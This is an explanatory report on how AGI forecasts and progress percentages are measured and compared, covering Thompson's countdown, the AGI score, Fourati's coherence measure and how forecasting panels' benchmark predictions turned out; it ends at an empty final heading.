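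Long horizons weaken the incentive to correct inaccurate market prices. Suppose a contract on AGI by 2050 trades at 10p, and a well-informed trader believes the true chance is only 5%. She can buy "no" for 90p and expect to get back 95p on average. That would be an excellent return over a month, but she has to wait 24 years, and in a savings account at 4% interest her 90p would grow to about £2.31. Neither she nor anyone else has a financial reason to correct the price, unless they hope to sell to another trader sooner.

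AGI adds a distortion of its own, because it might change what money is worth to the winner. Say that a trader gives AGI a 50% chance, but thinks that an extra pound would be only half as useful to her afterwards, since AGI would make most things cheap. Ignoring interest, she breaks even at the price p where her possible gain and loss balance:

0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 × p, so p = 1/3

She won't pay more than about 33p for the contract, although she thinks the chance of AGI is 50%. If most traders reasoned this way, the market would show a probability of 33% when its traders believed 50%.

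## Percentage scores of progress, and comparing figures on different scales

Analysts can convert survey answers, panel forecasts and market prices into probabilities, although this sometimes takes work. Many other published percentages about AI are not probabilities and cannot be converted into them, so anyone who sees "60%" in a headline first has to find out what it measures.

### Five meanings of 60%

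Here are five invented statements about robots that wash dishes. All of them could be true on the same day.

| Statement | What the 60% is | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 60% chance that a robot will pass the institute's trial by the end of 2029 | Probability of an event | Wait for the outcome, then score it along with the forecaster's other forecasts |
| The best robot scored 60% in this year's trial | Benchmark score | Repeat the trial, and see whether high scorers also cope in ordinary kitchens |
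| Robots are 60% of the way to doing all housework | Progress score | Ask for the list of abilities, the weight of each and the test for each |
| 60% of roboticists expect a robot to pass by 2029 | Share of respondents | Inspect the questionnaire, the sample and the answers |
| Robots do 60% of the washing-up at a hotel chain | Share of work | Count the dishes or the hours, after agreeing what counts as human help |

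Readers can easily mistake the share of respondents who expect an event for the event's probability. The 60% of roboticists who expect a pass might each put the chance at 51% while the rest put it at zero, for an average probability of about 31%. Or they might be certain while the rest are undecided at 50%, for an average of 80%. In both cases the 60% describes roboticists' opinions, so it would still be correct if no robot ever passed.

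*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI agents, says a benchmark score is valid only if the test captures the ability it is meant to measure (construct validity) and different raters score it consistently. One sign of construct validity is that the score predicts performance in real use. Two robots that both score 60% would be worth very different amounts to a buyer if one succeeded every time in 12 of 20 homes and never in the other eight, while the other succeeded on six attempts out of ten in every home.

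Some forecasters also express the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace predicted in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Progress scores are the hardest figures to check, because the goal has not been reached and someone has to decide how much each step towards it should count.

### Thompson's countdown

Alan Thompson, an Australian AI commentator and consultant, has maintained a single percentage for progress towards AGI since 2020. Thompson (2026), *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of the median human and can also act on the physical world through a body. His "short version" is much more demanding, requiring a machine as good as or better than a human in every aspect. Thompson notes that the median human can't build a house, so only the second definition requires a machine to build one.

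Thompson sets the percentage by judgment, without a formula. When he thinks a new system brings AGI closer, he raises the percentage and adds an entry to a public log with the date and the reason. He marks other news as "INFO" and leaves the percentage unchanged.

| Date | Countdown | What Thompson credited |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 20% | The Transformer, the design behind today's language models |
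| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 |
| May 2022 | 39% | Gato, a DeepMind system that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 64% | A new mathematical result found with a language model |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3 |
| March 2025 | 92% | Gemini Robotics |
| November 2025 | 96% | Nested Learning, a Google method for models that keep learning |
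| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2 |
| September 2026 | 99% | Helix 2.5, a humanoid robot system from the company Figure |

In early March 2025 the countdown stood at 90%. Thompson raised it to 91% when a paper written entirely by an AI system passed peer review. He raised it to 92% when Google released Gemini Robotics, citing a demonstration in which a robot dunked a toy basketball it had never seen before. A month later, he added two points for an update on a home robot called NEO. He doesn't explain in the log why he added twice as much for NEO as for the peer-reviewed paper.

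In November 2026 the countdown was still at 99%, because robots could not yet do the kind of multi-step assembly that IKEA furniture requires.

Thompson did set three markers along the way, which give readers something to compare the number with.

| Marker | What it stands for | When the countdown passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 50% | Helpful, honest and harmless AI, with a focus on truthfulness | June 2023, after a paper on making models more truthful |
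| Around 60% | A language model in a body that can move and handle things on its own | December 2023, after Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90% on a written exam |
| Around 80% | A robot that can walk into a strange house and make coffee, a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak | September 2024, after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons in text |

The percentage doesn't match the milestones very well. In his table of abilities, Thompson marks AI as failing at truthfulness until 2026, and in his log he credits a model with clearing that milestone only in October 2026, more than three years after the countdown passed 50%. The entries that took the countdown past 60% and 80% were about written tests. In September 2024 he logged a video of NEO making coffee in an unfamiliar house, but he didn't change the percentage, and his table marks that ability as failed in both 2024 and 2025.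 In September 2026 he credited Helix 2.5 with fulfilling the Wozniak test. Helix 2.5's three tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. His table already has a tick for IKEA assembly in 2026, which he describes in the log as the last thing missing.

One of Thompson's rules also makes it unclear what 100% would mean. He says that no single platform has to have all the abilities, as long as each ability has been demonstrated by at least one system. The countdown could therefore reach 100% without any machine meeting his definition. Metaculus rules this out by requiring a "unified" system.

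The points are also not equal steps. The countdown rose 25 points in 2023, 24 in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 3 in the first ten months or so of 2026. If a point always stood for the same amount of progress, AI would have nearly stopped improving, which is the opposite of what Thompson believes. More likely, he added fewer points because the score was getting close to its maximum of 100.

### What could have shown the countdown wrong?

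Several readers have extrapolated the countdown to estimate when it would reach 100%. In June 2023, one of them, Dennis Xiloj, gave the milestones and percentages to GPT-4, which projected AGI on 18 July 2025. Thompson published this projection and three others.

| Made in | Method | Predicted date of 100% | Countdown at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
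| October 2023 | Another reader's chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 again | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

All four dates have passed. The misses are understandable, because a straight line through 2023 and 2024 would have reached 100% in mid-2025, and the countdown slowed only at the start of 2025, after all four forecasts were made. But the forecasts were about what Thompson would write on his website, much as LEAP's scenario question was about how a panel would vote. If he had scored progress more generously and written 100% on 18 July 2025, Xiloj's forecast would have come true without any robot becoming more capable.

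The misses don't count against the countdown itself, and it is hard to think of anything that would. The July 2025 figure of 94% had no deadline or probability attached. If AGI arrives in 2027, the countdown will look about right, and if it arrives in 2060, Thompson can say that the last few points were the hard ones. The figure has also never gone down in the log. Someone estimating progress honestly should sometimes lower the figure, for example when an ability that seemed finished turns out to need more work, as truthfulness apparently did.

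Thompson came closest to a checkable forecast in October 2026, when he wrote that the final 1% depended on a single demonstration of multi-step fine assembly, which looked "imminent". To make this checkable, he would have to specify the piece of furniture to be assembled, a deadline and a probability. Even then, one demonstration might not be enough, because his November entry lists a robot's sense of temperature and texture as "still open".

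Thompson doesn't seem to change his past scores. The March 2025 and November 2026 copies of the countdown give the same percentages for the same events, back to late 2023. He later added one entry and removed another, but neither entry had changed the percentage. The countdown is best read as a consistent record of how impressed one well-informed person has been.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a progress score with published components. Its many authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental test results tend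 to correlate across people.

The list has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each and divides each one further. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for working out a hidden rule from feedback. An evaluator gives the system tasks of each kind, awards points and adds them up.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
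|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people keep changing the criteria for AGI because nobody has fixed them, and that the human mind is the only example of general intelligence available to copy. The breakdown also reveals weaknesses that engineering can hide. Developers give a model a very long text to work from because it can't remember past conversations, and they connect it to a search engine because its own recall is unreliable. A user might think such a system has a good memory, but it scores zero on storing anything new. The score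 is also based on kinds of task instead of one fixed set of questions, so evaluators can reword the questions or write new ones, and a company can't raise its score just by training on the answers.

This is a large improvement on the countdown. Somebody who disagrees with the 57% can say which ability, and which points, they would change.

The total still depends on the weights. Doubling the weight of GPT-5's five strongest abilities would raise its score to 66%, and doubling the weight of its five weakest would lower it to 48%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, and they advise reporting all ten scores, not just the total. Most people who quote the 57% leave out the ten scores, probably because the total appears in the abstract.

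Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the score a flat checklist. He objects to its equal weights and to testing each system only once, since a single test can't show whether an ability lasts. Evaluators could address the second objection fairly easily by repeating the tests after a few weeks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, points out that standardised tests from human psychology are repeatable, but that this doesn't make them valid for machines. Psychologists can use a short memory test because people who do well on it usually do well on other memory tasks too. A language model might recite a hundred digits perfectly and then lose track of who is speaking in a story, in which case its digit score would not indicate a good memory in general, as a person's usually does. The paper also criticises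 the definition for not specifying whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect scores to vary between evaluators, and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable. Several independent totals for the same model would show how large the differences are.

Thompson objected that the new score sets the bar at a well-educated person when AGI had always meant an average one, that psychologists dispute the underlying theory, and that the score ignores the body. When the paper appeared, his own countdown stood at 95%. He had put GPT-4 at 48%, against 27% in the paper, and considered his 88% for o3 comparable to the paper's figure for GPT-5. The two scales have different goals, components and weights, so these numbers don't contradict one another. The scale that ignores the body gave the lower score, which is a little surprising, but the paper assigns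 10 points to learning continuously, and Thompson's countdown had passed 90% before he credited any system with that ability.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so later models have no official score. Their paper said that a score of 100% was "unlikely in the next year". This forecast has a clear event and a deadline of October 2026, but it gives no numerical probability, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it came true.

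### From 57% to 24% with the same data

Adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it shouldn't, since perfect mathematics is little help to a system that forgets every conversation. He combines the same ten scores using a family of averages called power means. With each score s written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and n scores in all:

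M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how heavily low scores count. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards zero it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati doesn't pick one value of p but averages over the whole range:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

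A score of zero would make every mean with p at or below zero equal to zero, so he replaces any score below one in a million with one in a million. This floor visibly affects the result for a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth.

| Way of combining the scores | Without the floor | With the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 25% |
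| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0.001% |
| Coherence score | 36% | 38% |

For GPT-5, Fourati reports an ordinary average of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. He started from a total one point higher than the paper's. GPT-5's coherence score is 24%, and GPT-4's is 7%.

The argument against simple addition is sound, but the new score is extremely sensitive to one entry. Fourati himself tried raising GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0% to 30% and found that the new score rose substantially. The effect already appears when the memory score rises by a single point. These figures use the ten scores from the original paper.

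| Points for memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 10 | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 1 out of 10 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| 3 out of 10 | 60% | 54% | 54% |

Giving GPT-5 one point for memory instead of none would have doubled its coherence score. Raising the floor from one in a million to 1% would have a similar effect, giving GPT-5 a score of about 36% even with no points for memory. Fourati's description of the floor as too small to affect the scores is true of each ability separately but not of the total.

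Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, where a zero again pulls the score down. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it got zero for working out hidden rules, a skill worth one point out of ten. He concludes that 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, but a safer conclusion is that the result depends mainly on how one treats zeros.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 solved between 10% and 18% of the puzzles in the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. But a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. If they had included more easy ones, GPT-5 might have scored 58%, which would have seemed to support the ordinary average instead. A better test would be to score a few dozen models both ways and see which ranking better predicts their performance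 on tasks that need several abilities at once.

### Anthropic's automation index

A share of work is at least a share of something people can count. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude had taken over most of the company's programming. In September Anthropic announced a broader measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. According to the company, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index's published definition allows Claude to lead work that people supervise. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

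An outside check would be fairly simple in principle. Anthropic could give an auditor a random sample of tasks with their full records, and two people who hadn't seen the model's ratings could decide separately who led each task. If they agreed with each other and with the model, the 26% would be much easier to trust. If they disagreed with each other, the problem would be that "leads" is ambiguous. A researcher who chooses the question, rejects two of Claude's plans and approves the third might reasonably think that she was leading.

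Even a correct share can mislead, because it depends on the unit. Suppose Claude leads six one-hour tasks and people lead four nine-hour tasks. Claude then leads 60% of the tasks, but they account for only 14% of the hours. A share can also rise without people handing over any work. If people lead 100 tasks in a laboratory and Claude adds 35 small analyses that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the new total, although people are as busy as before.

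The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. The Next Web reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. If writing code took up 40% of a project's time, and Claude now does 80% of the writing instantly, the project takes 32% less time. It therefore runs about 1.5 times as fast (1 / 0.68), not five times. Longer reviews could cancel some of that gain.

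### Tracing a number with no source

TechBullion (2026), a technology and business site, published an article by Vera Calloway in April about how quickly AGI forecasts have moved. According to the article, 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The article doesn't name the survey or give a source for the figure.

The sample size of 2,778 identifies the survey as the one by Grace and colleagues. Their paper gives 2047, not the article's 2040. In April 2026, those dates were 21 and 14 years away, so the error shortens the wait by a third. It also makes the researchers' forecast look closer than it was to those of the company executives with whom the article contrasts them.

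It is harder to tell where 2040 came from. It might be a typing error or a mistake copied from another website. It can't be a rounded version of the 2042 from the next wave of the survey, since AI Impacts published that result five months after the article. It might also come from the fixed-probabilities framing, where the pooled answers put the 50% point 17 years away, which is 2040 when counted from 2023. In that case, the writer quoted a real result but left out the half of the sample that saw the other framing. Without a source, nobody can tell whether the match is a coincidence.

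The article's main claim has a similar problem, because it wrongly attributes a figure to experts. Calloway writes that the "median expert estimate" for AGI has fallen to 2033, but the only 2033 in the article is the median on Metaculus, where anyone can make a forecast. The number itself is plausible. She mentions nearly 2,000 contributors, which fits the Metaculus question about the first general AI system, and that question's median was July 2032 the previous August.

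These two cases suggest that when a writer leaves out the source, a distinctive detail, such as an exact sample size, may still help a reader find the original and check the quoted figure. If the article had said only that "surveys" point to 2040, the reader would have had nothing to look up. Writers who omit the source usually also omit the wording of the question, the condition attached to it and the method of averaging, and a reader can't reconstruct these from the year.

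### Which headline forecasts can be compared?

Progress scores don't belong in a comparison of forecasts, because they don't contain a date. The most frequently quoted forecasts contain one, except for an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it estimated the rate at which AI systems are moving on to longer tasks.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Statistic | Respondents | Asked |
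|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 | 1,580 AI researchers in the whole survey | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply | None | 50% by 2098 | Same survey | December 2024 |
| LEAP | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | They agree before 2100 (80% likely) | Median year 2050 | Expert panel, 339 members at its start | April to May 2026 |
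| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | None | Median September 2027 | About 1,800 forecasters | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | None | Median November 2030 | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | None | The current trend | Task length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months | The group's own estimate | April 2026 |

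Comparisons within a row are the safest. LEAP's superforecasters and experts answered the same question in the same weeks and gave the same 80% chance that the condition would hold, so their medians, which are three years apart, can be compared without conversion.

Comparing two waves of one survey requires a small adjustment for the time between them. The AI Impacts date for HLMI moved from 2047 in the 2023 wave to 2042 in the 2024 wave. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait fell by six years, from 24 to 18, but one of those six years had passed between the surveys. For the Metaculus question about general AI, part of the movement from July 2032 to November 2030 could be due to the removal of the minimum score for each exam subject.

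The headline years from the 2023 AI Impacts survey (2047) and LEAP (2050) are not directly comparable, because LEAP's is conditional. Multiplying LEAP's conditional probabilities by 80% puts both on the same scale. The dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) used here are Adamczewski's, for the 2023 answers.

| Overall chance | AI Impacts, HLMI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2039 |
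| 50% | 2047 | about 2057 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2100 |

The gap at 50% grows from three years to about ten, and at 80% the order reverses. The reversal may come from how the answers were pooled rather than from differences in what the respondents believe, since the AI Impacts curve is an average and LEAP's figures are medians. A fair comparison would apply the same pooling method to both sets of raw answers, though the two groups would still be forecasting different events.

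No calculation can convert the Metaculus dates to the same scale as the others, because passing four tests and outperforming every professional are separate events with an unknown interval between them. Forecasters would have to supply the missing information. If LEAP asked its own panel the Metaculus question word for word, any difference from the Metaculus median would reflect who was forecasting. The difference between the panel's answers to that question and to LEAP's own would reflect how the two questions define the milestone.

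Converting the AI Futures Project's doubling rate into a date requires choosing a starting and a target task length, and assuming that the trend will continue. Going from tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours to tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a working year, requires seven doublings, or 28 to 32 months at that rate. The resulting date is for year-long tasks, which none of the other forecasts in the table is about.

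## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The headline dates forecast for general AI are all still in the future, but many shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Panels that predicted test scores a few years ahead mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, while famous people who made bold public predictions more often overestimated it.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to learn whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters had different views of the distant future. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through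 four stages of discussion, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

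| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
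| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If each row is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the participants had seen much less of what language models could do than anyone who answered a year later.

By contrast, forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they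 were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. This may help explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on both. On AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have been less accurate than the participants' forecasts, because scores rose by even more than the participants expected.

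Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average participant ahead of 84% of the others. There was weak evidence that this median was more accurate than the no-change rule, and no evidence that it was more accurate than trend extrapolation.

The organisers also divided the participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term records therefore give no reason yet to trust one side's long-term estimates over the other's. Skill may still carry over to long-term questions, because an accuracy ranking based on only 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which pushes the measured correlation towards zero.

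Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are badly suited to such risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and near-term events that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look together for such events. They sought questions, due by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most. One group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the other gave 0.12%. By Bayes' rule, moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

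The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

The LEAP panel began three years after the tournament, when the speed of AI progress was much easier to see, but its members still underestimated it. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for AGI, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, he scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He had expected more progress than most panel members on both benchmarks in the table below.

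| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Todd 97% | As above |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, end of 2030 | Median expert 33% | At least 33% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
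| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from international programming contests, and the published scores are confusing. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. LEAP's panellists answered a question about the hard problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. A commenter on the institute's post put this at five problems out of 15.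 The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

Todd says the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, but he doesn't name the problem set. Eight problems out of 15 is 53%, so he may be reporting a better result on the same hard problems. The figure also equals the paper's score for medium-difficulty problems, so somebody may have mixed up the two sets. Either way, the median expert's forecast of 14% was too low, and the median forecast for the end of 2030 was reached almost immediately.

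The form of the question may explain some of this miss. With 15 problems, each is worth nearly seven percentage points, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to solving about two problems. New problem sets appear regularly, and the institute says that a lower score on a later set cannot bring the result below 33%. Forecasters therefore had to predict the highest of several noisy scores, which tends to be well above the typical one.

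Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the older trend and the newer one. He also treated percentages as if they rose in equal steps. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% three years later, while continuing to double gives 32%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, but it's usually the better guess at the low scores where most new benchmarks start.

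His scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to discuss, and his conclusion supports an article he published in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also reports results that don't fit that conclusion. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

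### An unsolved problem in mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof, and Todd thinks validation could take several years.

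If the proof holds up, the survey's forecast was poor, but not as poor as the 28-year gap suggests. The median researcher gave a 50% chance by 2054 and could still have thought it might happen much sooner. Someone who expected the same chance each year, compounding to 50% over 30 years, would have given about 4.5% to the first two years. That is comparable to the 2.3% that superforecasters gave to the olympiad gold. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas.

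Even if the proof fails, other results may have settled the survey question. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, but the *Economist* article he links to reports this as a claim by OpenAI. The survey has no judge to decide whether any of those problems was long-standing enough to count.

Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of his skill. A few of the many public predictions about AI were bound to be right about mathematics, and people rarely look for the ones that were wrong.

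### Forecasters who did better

Not every group underestimated AI progress. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
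|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, especially for FrontierMath, where the score had to rise twentyfold. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and the best FrontierMath score jumped to 24%. The results are also provisional. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two other leading models, which were untested, might have done better.

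The same forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI did so in three areas, for which the median forecasts had been 60%, 65% and 30%. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

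The group's shorter forecasting horizon, one year rather than three, can't fully explain its greater accuracy, since many LEAP members missed by a wide margin over a similar period. Its members were mostly early in their careers, followed AI closely and expected it to advance very fast. Half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. People with that outlook would do well in a year of fast progress even without any particular skill at forecasting. Within the group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less so.

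Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Progress on the AI 2027 scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

### One cause behind many misses

When a panel underestimates AI progress in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the three errors are not independent. The same models take all the tests, and a model that improves on one usually improves on the others. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are positively correlated with scores on the three other benchmarks in its table, perhaps because all five partly measure one underlying ability. If that ability grows faster than forecasters expect, all their forecasts will be too low.

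An invented example shows how much difference this makes. A forecaster is considering ten milestones. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will advance fast, in which case each milestone has a 90% chance of being reached. Otherwise each has a 5% chance. Her probability for any one of them is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%

AI then advances fast, and systems reach nine of the ten milestones. If the milestones were independent, nine or more successes at 22% each would happen about once in 100,000 times, and we would have to conclude that the forecaster was very bad at forecasting. But she gave fast progress a 20% chance, and nine or more successes a 74% chance if progress was fast, so she gave this result a chance of about 15% (0.2 × 0.74). Her one moderately unlucky judgement, about the speed of progress, counted against her in nine forecasts.

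The same reasoning applies to the four AI results from the 2022 tournament. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column of the table. The superforecasters would then have given all four results together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500, so the outcomes would favour the experts by 65 to 1. At the other extreme, a single cause would decide all four results, and enough progress for the olympiad gold would also be enough for the other three. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the outcomes would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these two, but nobody has measured it.

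Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate AI progress have reason to raise their next forecasts. But their misses don't show that they forecast badly in general, or that whoever gave the highest numbers forecasts well. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will rank first when progress is fast and last if it slows.

The tournament's climate questions help test forecasting skill separately from guesses about the speed of AI, because the price of hydrogen depends on things other than the ability of language models. An organiser can also look for errors that the overall pace of AI progress can't explain. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts put SWE-bench Verified 26 points above Cybench, but Cybench finished slightly ahead. Faster overall progress wouldn't have reversed their order. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench,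 which tests hacking ability. If so, those respondents misjudged the companies, and a forecaster who avoided that mistake showed some skill beyond guessing the speed of AI.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

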